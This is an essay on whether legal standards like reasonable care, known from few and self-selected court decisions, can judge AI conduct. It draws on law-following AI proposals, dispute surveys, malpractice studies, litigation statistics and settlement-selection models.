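# Rare and unrepresentative court cases as a limit on legal standards for judging AI

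## Legal standards, decided cases and the proposal to judge AI by them

A legal standard is a general test of conduct, such as "reasonable care", that someone, usually a court, applies to the particular facts afterwards. With a legal rule, such as a speed limit, people know in advance what is required. Much of the law on accidents, professional work and managing other people's money consists of standards. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, lawyers learn what a standard requires largely by reading past court decisions that applied it.

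In recent years, legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed that AI systems should learn from the law or obey it, including its standards. Lawyers mostly take for granted that judges decide very few of the events to which a standard applies, and that those events are not a random sample. It is an open question whether a standard known through so few, unrepresentative cases can be used to judge billions of actions by machines.

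### A puddle in a supermarket

A shopper slips on a puddle in a supermarket aisle and breaks a wrist. A rule for supermarkets might read "inspect every aisle every thirty minutes and keep a log". The manager would know in advance what the rule required, and anyone with the log could check whether the shop had complied. The law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, is mostly less specific. It requires the shop to take reasonable care to keep its floor safe, without stating how often to inspect it.

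Decided cases bring a legal standard closer to a numerical rule. In an invented example, one court holds a shop liable, meaning legally responsible, for a puddle that lay in the aisle for two hours while staff walked past it. Another court finds a shop not liable when a customer drops a jar and the next customer slips on the spill within a minute. A judge who later hears a case about a puddle that lay for twenty-five minutes can compare it with both, and her decision gives the next judge a third case to use.

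*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), a law-review article on what legal theorists and AI researchers can learn from each other, opens with a judge in roughly this position. She looks first at statutes and then at earlier decisions. She finds a pattern in how courts applied the law to different sets of facts and extends it to the facts of her case. Sometimes several extensions fit the old cases equally well. In Caputo's account, the judge then chooses among them based on considerations such as justice, equity, policy or principle, which matter more the less the new case resembles the old ones.

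The line between rules and standards is blurry in practice. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, contrasts a speed limit of 60 miles per hour with an instruction to drive "reasonably", and points out that a driver who sticks to the limit may get a passenger to hospital too late. Rules also leave room for disagreement. In an experiment Nay cites, fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations when run on the same driving data. Some laws combine rules and standards. In many American states, a driver above a fixed blood-alcohol level automatically counts as intoxicated, while below that level the court weighs the evidence. Rules generally take more effort to write than standards but less to apply.

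Most slips never reach a judge, and there are legal terms for the stages at which they stop. If the shopper believes that the shop wronged her, she has a grievance. If she asks the shop to pay, she has made a claim, and if the shop resists, there is a dispute. A dispute may end in adjudication, a decision by a court or similar body, either after a trial or on a motion (a request for a ruling, often made before any trial). Or the two sides may reach a settlement, in which the shop's insurer pays some amount and the shopper drops the matter without anyone deciding who was right.

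Only adjudication can produce a precedent, a past decision that later courts follow or must take into account. Not every adjudication produces one. For example, a jury that finds a defendant liable without explaining why gives later courts no reasons to follow.

Someone who studies shop floors through precedents alone will see only the puddles that hurt somebody badly enough to be worth a lawyer's time, in disputes that the parties failed to settle. They will not see the puddles that were mopped up, the falls that caused only bruises, or the claims that an insurer paid. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from those not observed.

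### Who wants to use law for AI, and what they rely on

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. At present, AI companies largely decide what their systems should aim at. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge, summarizes the case for using law instead. Democratically enacted law has a legitimacy that a company's moral principles lack, and it comes from a short list of authoritative sources, including case law. Its prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and there are established procedures for settling disagreements about what it means. This last advantage depends on adjudication, so it is worth less for an act that no court will ever consider.

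Nay relies on decided cases more heavily than most. Nay argues that no developer can list the right action for every situation a system may meet. Training covers only a sparse subset of these situations, so the system has to generalise. Legislators and parties to contracts face the same problem, and standards are one way they deal with it. Nay therefore wants to turn legal texts into training data that record a situation, what someone did in it, and how a court valued the act.

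A prototype turns court opinions into records that pair each action with the court's view of it. In one example, M&T Bank sponsors a retirement plan for its employees and appoints or removes members of the committee that administers it. The record lists the court's view of this as "unsure". The bank later adds six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it has bought, and the record lists the court's view as "negative". Nay hopes that a model given enough of these records could learn how a fiduciary behaves, meaning someone the law obliges to put another person's interests first.

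Under this plan, the system learns the standard from past applications and developers build it in before the system is deployed, so no new court ruling is needed. Where there is no court opinion, legal experts could supply the judgment, and Nay notes that the United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers. Still, the M&T record exists because somebody took the bank to court and a judge wrote an opinion. There is no such record for banks whose retirement plans nobody challenged, however well or badly those banks behaved.

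Caputo is more interested in how judges reason than in what they have decided. A judge works out new answers from the pattern of precedent, as a model does from the pattern of its training data, and both need something more when the pattern supports several answers. Caputo looks for this in legal theory, particularly in ways of combining general principles with concrete cases. If it is the method that carries over to AI, a skewed set of court decisions may do less harm, but a model that reasons by analogy still needs cases from somewhere.

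In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as a human worker would. They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, even when ordered to. Their proposal relies on the ability of current models to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a handful of laws into code. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, keep up with changes to it, and consult lawyers in hard cases.

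They offer this as a complement to liability lawsuits, which come after the harm. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop doubted that lawsuits alone would do enough, because AI companies carry insurance and, according to Lawfare, the comparable experiment in cybersecurity seems not to have improved security practices much.

The proposal would place legal duties on AI agents themselves without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical review. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that, whatever their legal status, agents that take consequential actions "will behaviorally either comply with or violate law". This is plainly right for a speed limit, but for reasonable care it assumes that the law already determines whether each act complies, including all the acts on which no court has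 ruled or will rule.

Caputo and O'Keefe, with fifteen others, also wrote the broadest statement of the programme, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how AI developers could use the content of law as a target for behaviour, its methods of interpretation as a guide to reasoning, and its institutions, such as fiduciary duty, as templates for design. The content of law includes standards, and the paper gives the example of a medical diagnosis system that complies with the legal standards of care. It presents all this as a minimum for good behaviour.

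They also count disputes among the law's strengths, because courts test legal rules in real conflicts and the law becomes more complete as precedents accumulate. By contrast, the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave have traditionally offered few concrete applications. The comparison seems fair, but precedents accumulate where people sue and refuse to settle, which may not be where an AI system most needs guidance.

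### What the proposals concede about case law

None of these writers treats case law as free of bias. Nay acknowledges socio-economic, racial and gender bias in legal data, says that many past legal actions represent institutional prejudice and partisan politics, and cites a study by Keith Carlson and colleagues of bias in the pool of published US appellate opinions. The suggested remedies are to weight legal sources by how well they express the views of citizens, including historically marginalised groups, and to borrow statistical corrections from research on fairness in machine learning. These remedies might help with existing opinions, but they can't give weight to opinions that were never written.

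Kolt and colleagues concede that law is often silent on important moral questions, and that judicial decisions can reflect or amplify existing inequalities. AI systems trained on those decisions might magnify the effect. They add that legislators wrote most laws for people, with human limits in mind, and expected only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law could disrupt practices that the public quietly accepts, such as speeding in a medical emergency. Nobody designed existing law for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. Some of these decisions may be harmless when one person makes them but harmful at machine speed and scale.

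These are concessions about what the law contains and whom it was made for. The survey does not cover settlement or which disputes reach a decision.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection puts that question together with the sheer number of things AI systems do.

1. Courts adjudicate only a very small share of the conduct to which a standard such as reasonable care applies.
2. The conduct they adjudicate differs systematically from the conduct they don't.
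3. What the standard requires in particular situations comes largely from those adjudicated cases.
4. AI systems act in far larger numbers than people do, and often in situations unlike those in the cases.

Therefore nobody can use such a standard, on its own, to judge most of what AI systems do.

Rarity and unrepresentativeness are separate problems, and either would be less serious alone. A pollster who questions a thousand voters chosen at random learns a good deal about millions of them, while a radio station that hears from a million listeners who chose to phone in may learn very little. The objection to relying on court cases is that they are both few and self-selected.

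The claim that the standard gets its content from decided cases seems the easiest to dispute without empirical evidence. Judges and jurors know about puddles from ordinary life. Statutes, regulators' guidance and trade customs also help define reasonable care. Nay would add the opinions of practising lawyers, and Caputo's judge can fall back on principle. If most of the content comes from sources like these, a skew in the decided cases matters less.

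But this reply weakens one argument for preferring law to ethics as a guide for AI, which is that law is concrete and authoritative. Decided cases are a large part of what makes it so, and the more law's defenders rely on common sense and general values instead, the less of that advantage they keep.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI agent decide when to clean its floors. The agent monitors cameras in 1,000 shops and decides once a minute, in each shop, whether to send someone with a mop. Over a twelve-hour day, it makes 720,000 decisions. A handful might lead to a fall, and perhaps one of those falls to a lawsuit that a court decides years later.

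The situation also differs from the invented cases, where it mattered how long the puddle had been there because employees can't stand in every aisle. The agent can see every aisle all the time. Two hours was too long and one minute was excusable for people with other things to do, but it isn't obvious how long would be too long or excusable for the agent.

### Four jobs for a standard

People might want the standard for at least four purposes. These purposes require different things of past cases, so the objection may succeed against some of them and fail against others.

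One use of a legal standard is to guide conduct in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues have this use in mind when they propose that an agent work out what the law requires before it acts and refuse to do anything illegal. To do this, the agent needs some idea of where the law draws the line, or at least of which actions are safely legal. The cleaning agent could send a mop at the first sign of a drip, but that much caution closes aisles and exhausts staff. How much caution is enough depends on how well anyone can locate the line.

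A standard might also supply training examples, as in Nay's records of what fiduciaries did and how courts judged it. The coverage of these examples matters because a model has to learn what acceptable conduct looks like in ordinary circumstances, as well as what conduct leads to litigation. It also has to apply what it learns to situations that appear in no example.

Someone can also judge a single act, for example by deciding whether the cleaning agent fell short of reasonable care when it left a puddle alone for four minutes in one shop one afternoon. Courts do this for human conduct, sometimes with few close precedents. Kolt and colleagues also suggest an automated version, in which a filter checks a proposed action against legal sources and blocks it if it would break the law. A verdict on a single act requires the facts of the case and a decision-maker whose answer other people have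 reason to accept, but it doesn't obviously require a representative sample of similar cases.

Measuring how often a system misbehaves is a different task. The chain, its insurer or a regulator may want to know what fraction of those 720,000 daily decisions fell below the standard, and whether the next version of the software does better. Kolt and colleagues propose benchmarks, expert review and studies of deployed systems for purposes like this. Estimating that fraction requires judging ordinary decisions, including the ones that hurt nobody and drew no complaint. A chain that lost two lawsuits last year might have a careful agent, or a careless one whose mistakes rarely injured customers.

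## Surveys, hospital records and court statistics on how much conduct reaches a court

Researchers can't easily tell from court files how little conduct courts decide, because a file exists only once somebody has sued. To test the first premise of the objection, they have had to start with ordinary households or hospital records and follow each problem to see how far it went.

### From a grievance to a court filing

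*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) estimates how many problems such as car accidents, unpaid debts and trouble with a landlord turn into lawsuits. It uses a telephone survey from January 1980, in which interviewers called about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five US federal court districts (South Carolina, New Mexico, eastern Pennsylvania, eastern Wisconsin and central California). They asked whether anyone in the household had had any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years. For most kinds, they counted only problems worth $1,000 or more, roughly $4,000 in today's money.

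About 40% of households had at least one grievance on this scale. People had asked the other side for redress in 71.8% of the grievances that were over by the time of the interview. The other side rejected or resisted 62.6% of those claims, which made them disputes. Disputants used a lawyer in 23.0% of these disputes and took 11.2% to court.

For every 1,000 serious grievances, there were 718 claims (1,000 × 0.718) and 449 disputes (718 × 0.626). Lawyers were involved in about 103 of the disputes (449 × 0.230). About 50 disputes, or one for every twenty grievances, led to a court filing (449 × 0.112), which is only the first step in a lawsuit.

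The figures behind the average differ widely by kind of problem. In the table, torts are civil wrongs such as careless injury or damage to property, and post-divorce problems are quarrels between former spouses over matters like alimony and visits to children.

| Per 1,000 grievances | All kinds | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
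| Disputes with a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

People with tort grievances nearly always made a claim, and in about three-quarters of cases the other side agreed without disputing the claim. Miller and Sarat attributed this to insurance companies, which handle such claims routinely. In their original article, most of these claimants seemed to have accepted a compromise. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, traced that result to a programming error that had swapped full and partial payment. On the corrected figures, 85% of tort claimants got everything they asked for.

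If a driver plainly ran a red light and the insurer pays in full within a month, no judge writes that running the light was careless. Some of the clearest examples of bad driving are presumably settled this way and never reach a court.

Different reasons keep discrimination grievances from becoming claims. About 14% of households reported such a grievance, but only 29.4% of these grievances led to a claim. In another 26.6%, the person complained but asked for nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone who has lost out on a job needs to find work more than to pursue a dispute, and that people who assert themselves risk being seen as troublemakers. Many were also unsure whether the law covered what had happened to them. Of those who did make a claim, 58% got nothing.

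A post-divorce grievance was more than fifty times as likely as a discrimination grievance to reach a court, partly because former spouses often need a court order to change their arrangements. Court files therefore gave a badly distorted picture of the mix of grievances Americans had in 1980. *The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011), a review of research on complaining and claiming, counts this variation by type of problem among the field's central findings. These figures are good evidence that some kinds of problem reach court far more often than others, but they can't show whether the discrimination cases that reach court involve worse employers than the ones that don't.

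The survey figures have other limits. The five districts were not a random sample of the country, the interviewers missed households without telephones, and one person answered for each household. People may remember harm done to them better than harm they did. Excluding car accidents, 2.8% of households said that someone else had injured them or damaged their property, while 0.5% said that anyone had accused them of doing so. A grievance is also only a belief, and nobody checked whether the landlord or employer had in fact done wrong.

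The 1980 survey's $1,000 floor probably makes people look more likely to make claims over everyday troubles than they are. In that survey, 87.3% of consumer grievances led to a claim, compared with 33% to 80% in six earlier studies of consumer problems that Miller and Sarat list.

A much newer survey, reported in Ames, Gallop and colleagues' *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report* (2024), also covers smaller problems. It drew on 10,324 interviews, most of them online, with adults in England and Wales. The researchers asked about "everyday problems" so that people would not leave out things they did not think of as legal. In the previous 18 months, half of the respondents had had at least one problem of a kind that a court or tribunal might resolve. Of these, 5% used a court or tribunal. The share rises to 12% when ombudsmen and mediation are included, according to the Ministry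 of Justice's infographic on the same survey, *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023*.

Only 11% of people with a problem thought of it as a legal one at first. Of those who did not go to court, 14% had considered going and decided against it, most often because of the cost of a lawyer, the stress or the court fees. Responses also varied widely with the kind of problem. A formal process was used by 38% of people with a relationship breakdown, while 70% of those with a consumer problem relied on self-help alone.

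This 5% matches the 1980 figure of 50 filings per 1,000 grievances only by coincidence. Miller and Sarat counted grievances of at least a certain size, while Ames and colleagues counted people with problems of any size, in another country and over a shorter period. Both surveys do show that courts play a direct part in a small minority of the problems people report.

### Wrongs that nobody names

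People can tell an interviewer only about problems they have noticed. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the development of a dispute into three steps, which they call naming, blaming and claiming. A person first has to recognise that an experience has injured them, then hold another person or organisation responsible, which turns the injury into a grievance, and finally ask that party for a remedy.

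Shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years used to take trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they named it as an injury instead of regarding it as normal. Even then, a worker had to blame his employer or the manufacturer before he could make a claim.

Felstiner and colleagues also imagine a population exposed to radiation, in which 30% of people will develop cancer but only 10% know they are sick. Two-thirds of the victims would then have no grievance to report, however carefully the interviewer asked. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, likewise argue that Miller and Sarat's survey could not capture injuries that the victims never perceived.

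The household count begins after naming and blaming, which helps explain an apparent conflict between the two works. Felstiner and colleagues hold that most problems drop out at the early stages, whereas in the household figures most people with a grievance make a claim and the steepest fall comes later, between dispute and court. The 1,000 at the top of the table leaves out injuries that dropped out before naming and blaming were complete. The share of all injuries that reach a court must therefore be smaller than one in twenty, though nobody can tell from surveys alone how much smaller.

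Later researchers have found the three steps too simple. Kritzer cites work suggesting that people sometimes decide to seek compensation before they settle on someone to blame. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that use or refer to the scheme, and describes an early phase shaped by institutions, local culture and the people the injured person talks to. Injuries that nobody notices still drop out, but these findings mean that the filter is partly social, so the cases that get through it will reflect who has knowledgeable friends as well as who has suffered harm.

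Decisions by software seem especially easy to miss. A job applicant rejected by an AI system for a bad reason usually receives the same email as one rejected for a good reason.

### Hospital records and malpractice claims

One way round the problem is to have experts look for wrongs whether or not anybody has complained. The best-known attempt is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which used a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. Reviewers read the patients' medical records for injuries caused by medical care and judged which were due to negligence, meaning care below the legal and professional standard. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records to a statewide list of malpractice claims.

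Localio and colleagues identified 280 patients whom negligent care had injured, of whom eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they estimated that 1.53% of such injuries led to a claim, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%. The interval is wide because so few patients filed, but even at the upper end, about 97 in 100 negligent injuries led to no claim.

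The same study estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims across the state, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. That ratio overstates how often negligent injuries lead to claims, because most claims in the sample did not arise from a negligent injury, at least in the reviewers' judgment. Only 8 of the 47 claims in the main analysis, or 17%, matched one. If 17% of the 3,570 statewide claims did so too, there were about 600 such claims for 27,179 negligent injuries, or roughly 2%, compared with about 13% if every claim is counted. This rough estimate is close to the weighted figure.

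The Harvard Medical Practice Study seemed to support two criticisms of malpractice law, that few victims of malpractice file claims and that most people who do file are not victims. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions about the Validity of Medical Malpractice Claims* (Baker 2005) finds strong evidence for the first, including from studies that used quite different methods, but weak evidence for the second.

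Part of the problem is that expert reviewers with the full hospital record disagreed about negligence in more than a quarter of the cases where the question arose. To check reliability, two teams reviewed the same 318 records, and the researchers reported 93% agreement about negligence. But a team considered negligence only after deciding that medical care had caused an injury, and in most of the records neither team found such an injury. Among the records where at least one team did, Baker calculates 73% agreement. He mistakenly adds 35 and 34 to get 79, and correcting the sum lowers the figure to about 70%.

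The process also leaned towards finding no negligence, because only reviewers who thought they saw negligence had to stop and reconsider. A hospital record may also not show that a doctor outside the hospital missed the disease months earlier. The Harvard team listed 17 borderline claims, such as alleged failures to diagnose and cases on which reviewers disagreed. If all 17 had involved negligence, the share of claims involving a negligent injury would have risen from 17% to about 50%.

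The first finding holds even on the assumptions most generous to the legal system that the numbers allow. If we add all 17 to the claims that matched negligence, and leave out every borderline case among patients who never claimed, we get 25 claims for 297 negligent injuries. That is about 8% before any weighting, so more than nine in ten victims still made no claim.

Anderson goes further than Baker in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, arguing that the study's flaws make its data virtually useless for public policy. Anderson was writing for a malpractice insurer, which has an obvious interest in the question. Lawyers who represent patients have the opposite interest, and the wide agreement among other studies that claiming rates are low seems a better guide than either side. Reviewers have since examined a far larger set of 1,452 claims to see whether they had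 merit.

The hospital data also allow a comparison within a single kind of conduct, which the household survey could not. Reviewers found negligence behind 17% of the claims, but in only about 1% of all the patients in the sample. The Harvard team told New York State that a claim might therefore be an efficient way to screen for negligence. That is welcome for a court deciding who should pay, but anyone who used claims to estimate how often doctors are negligent would get a figure at least seventeen times too high.

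### How lawsuits end

A filed claim can still end before anyone decides it. US federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached a trial, according to *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* from U.S. Courts. In the year to June 1990, 9,263 of 213,429 closed cases had reached a trial (4.3%).

The 2025 percentage makes the change look bigger than it was. When thousands of people sue over the same product, a judicial panel can send their cases nationwide to one judge for pretrial work. When those cases close together, they can sharply increase the national number of terminations. In U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*, the northern district of Florida accounts for 149,260 of the year's terminations, more than a third of the national total, although people filed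 only 3,248 new cases there. Without that district, the trial rate is about 0.65%, still less than a sixth of the 1990 rate. The number of trials also fell, and that fall doesn't depend on how many terminations are counted.

Even cases that go to trial yield few precedents. Juries heard 1,182 of the 1,681 trials and normally give no reasons for their verdicts, although the judge may explain some rulings during the trial.

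But judges can decide cases without a trial. George and Yoon (2022), in *The Visible Trial*, confirm that federal trials declined between 1980 and 2019, but argue that the emphasis on this decline obscures what judges do. A judge can dismiss a lawsuit because the complaint, even if true, describes nothing unlawful, or grant summary judgment, which ends a case when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial to resolve. Both are adjudications and can produce precedents.

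Eisenberg reports how 1,672 federal employment discrimination cases from 1988 to 2003 ended. Courts dismissed 19% of them, and plaintiffs lost another 18% on summary judgment. The parties settled 58%, mostly early. Only 6% went to trial, and plaintiffs won about a third of those. Courts decided 100 cases if only trials are counted, but about 710, or 42%, if dismissals and summary judgments are included.

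The 0.4% trial rate therefore understates the share of lawsuits that courts decide, perhaps by a large factor. But the plaintiff lost in all 610 cases that ended by a ruling before trial. Most plaintiffs who got past summary judgment settled, so no court ruled on whether their employers had behaved badly. As a result, the final decisions show a good deal about what employers may do and less about what they may not do.

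The common claim that 95% or more of lawsuits settle comes from the same confusion. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) trace it to researchers who subtracted the number of trials from the number of cases and counted all the remaining cases as settlements. Applied to the 2025 federal figures, that method would give a settlement rate above 99%.

Alexander and colleagues trained a language model on millions of entries from dockets, the running logs that courts keep of each case, and used it to classify events in 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. In about 57% of the cases, the parties had resolved all or part of the lawsuit themselves. A plaintiff may, for example, settle with one defendant while a judge rules on the claim against another. The study left out mass litigation and matters such as Social Security appeals where the usual idea of a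 settlement doesn't fit.

Earlier studies that Alexander and colleagues cite found settlement rates from 20% to 84%, depending on the place and the type of case. In *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) studied about 3,300 federal cases from two districts and got different rates depending on whether they treated settlement as a sign that the plaintiff had succeeded or as the absence of a final ruling. For federal civil cases in general, the rate seems closer to two-thirds than to 99%.

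State courts handle far more of the country's lawsuits, but their statistics are harder to interpret. Langton and Cohen (2008), in *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, estimate that these courts held about 26,950 tort, contract and property trials in 2005. People filed about 7.4 million civil claims of all kinds that year. In places that reported both trials and total cases closed, trials made up about 3% of the tort, contract and property cases closed.

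Other counts vary widely depending on what they include. *Trial Trends and Implications for the Civil Justice System*, from the National Center for State Courts, reports that about 3.1 million cases ended in 2002, including 17,617 with jury trials and 469,547 with bench trials, which are held before a judge alone. Fewer than 1% of cases had a jury trial, but nearly 16% had a trial of either kind. The most likely explanation for the high number of bench trials is that some courts record a brief hearing as one. Kritzer describes a similar problem in comparisons between countries. One comparison ranked Germany as the most litigious nation, perhaps only because it included Germany's labour courts, while other countries send labour matters to bodies that nobody counts as courts.

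In a later study by the same centre, *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015), only 4% of cases ended in formal adjudication, including summary judgment. Three-quarters of all judgments were for less than $5,200, and for most people with a lawyer, taking a case through trial would have cost far more than it was worth, which explains much of the low rate.

Applying these rates to the household figures gives an estimate of how many serious grievances courts decide. If 50 of every 1,000 reach a court and courts formally adjudicate 4% of those, they decide two. At the much higher 16% rate from the 2002 count, they decide eight. The calculation combines surveys and court records from different decades, and the mix of cases has surely changed, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, even if courts had adjudicated every case filed, they would have decided only 50 of every 1,000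 grievances.

### AI activity beside the courts

Companies that run AI systems publish some figures on how many people use them. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users and two million businesses (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The total covers ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and a product that connects to a user's other applications. It counts only one company's users and gives little indication of how much the systems do for each of them.

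Even if each active user made only one request a month, there would be 12 billion requests a year, or about 7 million for each of the 1,681 federal civil trials. Adding the 26,950 state trials of 2005 lowers the ratio to about 400,000 to 1. The true number of requests must be many times higher, since many people use these systems daily and an AI agent may take dozens of steps to carry out one instruction. Almost none of the trials concerned AI, and there are still few lawsuits of any kind about it.

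Ratios like this compare different kinds of things. Most requests, such as one for a soup recipe, harm no one and give nobody a reason to complain. Human driving would produce an equally striking ratio if someone counted every turn of the steering wheel, since most turns don't lead to a crash.

Drawing on the legal scholar Richard Lempert, Miller and Sarat discuss a better way to choose a baseline. One could compare the number of malpractice suits with the number of visits to doctors, or with some measure of bad medicine, such as unnecessary operations. The choice matters a great deal. In the New York hospital data, there were claims for 0.13% of hospital stays but for 1.53% of negligent injuries, a rate more than ten times as high. Published figures on AI use provide only the equivalent of visits to doctors.

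An invented error rate can illustrate the second sort. If one request in a million seriously wronged somebody, there would be 12,000 wrongs a year. If the victims claimed as rarely as the New York patients did, they would make about 180 claims. If all of those became lawsuits and courts adjudicated 4% of them, as in the state-court study, there would be about seven decisions. The gap would then be about 1,600 to one, rather than millions to one. Seven decisions a year might be enough to develop a body of law slowly, but they would provide very little basis for judging the other 11,993 wrongs.

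Even this comparison may be unfair to courts, because a single lawsuit can cover a great deal of conduct. If a judge finds that an AI system was carelessly designed, the finding may apply to every request that the same version handled, whereas a ruling about one careless driver is little help in judging the next. This advantage grows with the number of identical copies in use. It is smaller where the fault lies in how the system responded to particular circumstances, as with the cleaning agent that left one puddle for four minutes on a busy afternoon.

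Some requests that lead to no harm still need to be counted. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user checks with a pharmacist before taking it, a court has nothing to decide, but a regulator assessing how carefully the chatbot gives medical advice would want to count that answer.

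## Mathematical models of which disputes go to trial

The second premise of the objection is that the disputes courts decide differ from the rest. Counts of lawsuits show how few disputes courts decide, but not how those disputes differ. Economists and legal scholars have studied the difference with mathematical models of bargaining. They make assumptions about what each side knows and wants, then work out which disputes the two sides would settle. Most of these models leave out rulings on motions and assume every dispute that doesn't settle goes to trial.

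### When a settlement is possible

Suppose the shopper who slipped on the puddle sues the supermarket. She is the plaintiff and the supermarket is the defendant. The standard model describes their positions with a few symbols.

- J is the judgment, the amount the shop must pay if she wins.
- P_p is the plaintiff's own estimate of her chance of winning.
- P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same thing, the plaintiff's chance of winning.
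- C_p and C_d are what a trial would cost each side in lawyers' fees and other expenses.
- S_p and S_d are what it would cost each side to negotiate a settlement.

Each side pays its own costs whoever wins, and cares only about the average sum it can expect to gain or lose. If the shopper goes to trial, she can expect P_p·J − C_p. If she settles for some amount, she keeps that amount less S_p. She therefore accepts anything above

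P_p·J − C_p + S_p.

The shop expects a trial to cost it P_d·J + C_d, and a settlement costs it the amount paid plus S_d. It therefore pays anything up to

P_d·J + C_d − S_d.

If her minimum is below the shop's maximum, the amounts in between make up the settlement range, and any of them would leave both sides better off than a trial. If her minimum is higher, no amount suits both of them and they go to trial. Let C stand for the two trial costs added together and S for the two settlement costs added together. Rearranging the terms shows that a trial follows when

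P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J.

The left side is how much more optimistic the shopper is about her case than the shop is. The right side is their combined savings from settling, as a fraction of the judgment. This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, named after three scholars who worked on it in the early 1970s. *AI and the law* (2024) derives a version for a customer who suspects a car dealer of carelessness. That version leaves out the costs of settling, and the omission makes the settlement range slightly wider.

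Suppose J is $60,000, a trial costs each side $10,000 and a settlement costs each side $1,000. Settling then saves the two sides $18,000 in total, or 0.3 of the judgment. If both sides put her chances of winning at 50%, she accepts anything above $21,000 and the shop pays up to $39,000. If both put them at 90%, the range runs from $45,000 to $63,000. But if she thinks she has a 70% chance and the shop thinks she has 30%, she wants at least $33,000 and the shop offers at most $27,000, so they go to trial.

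A strong case is therefore no more likely to reach trial than a weak one, provided the two sides agree about how strong it is. A trial is more likely when more money is at stake, because the same saving from settling is then a smaller fraction of the judgment.

The condition assumes that two sides always settle when some amount suits both. Klerman and Lee (2025) point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of this literature, that this is much less obvious than the fact that they can't settle when no amount does. With $18,000 to divide, the shopper may hold out for $39,000 and the shop for $21,000 until they end up in court. Gelbach (2016) notes that the condition fell out of favour because it is hard to derive from the behaviour of parties who each pursue their own interest. It is still the core of the best-known model of which cases go to trial.

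### Priest and Klein's model

The settlement condition takes the two estimates as given. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) derives them from honest mistakes about what the defendant did.

They began by placing every dispute on a line according to the defendant's conduct, with worse conduct further to the right. A dispute's position on the line is y. For puddles, y could be the number of minutes the shop left the floor wet. The decision threshold, T, is the point at which a court would switch from no liability to liability. The court sees y accurately, so the plaintiff is certain to win if y is above T and certain to lose if it is below.

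Each side estimates y with some error, ε. The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors are independent of each other, average zero, and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, which means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within σ of the true value.

Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong, so it works out how likely it is that the true y lies above T:

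P_p = Φ((y_p − T)/σ) and P_d = Φ((y_d − T)/σ).

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. A plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the threshold puts her chance of winning at 50%, since the true value is equally likely to be on either side.

If the plaintiff's estimate of the defendant's conduct is exactly on the threshold and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff puts her chances of winning at 50% and the defendant puts them at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates move two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff puts her chances at about 2% and the defendant puts them at about 0.1%, a gap of only about 2 points. Klerman and Lee use these two examples, and the table adds some others. In every row, the two estimates are one standard deviation apart.

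| Plaintiff's estimate, in standard deviations from T | Defendant's estimate | P_p | P_d | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above | 2 above | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 |
| 1 above | at T | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| ½ above | ½ below | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| at T | 1 below | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| 1 below | 2 below | 16% | 2% | 14 |
| 2 below | 3 below | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2 |

If settling saves 0.3 of the judgment, as in the supermarket example, a case goes to trial only if the gap is more than 30 points. Only the three rows near the threshold have a gap that large. Close cases therefore tend to go to trial and clear ones to settle, even though the parties' errors about the facts are just as large in both.

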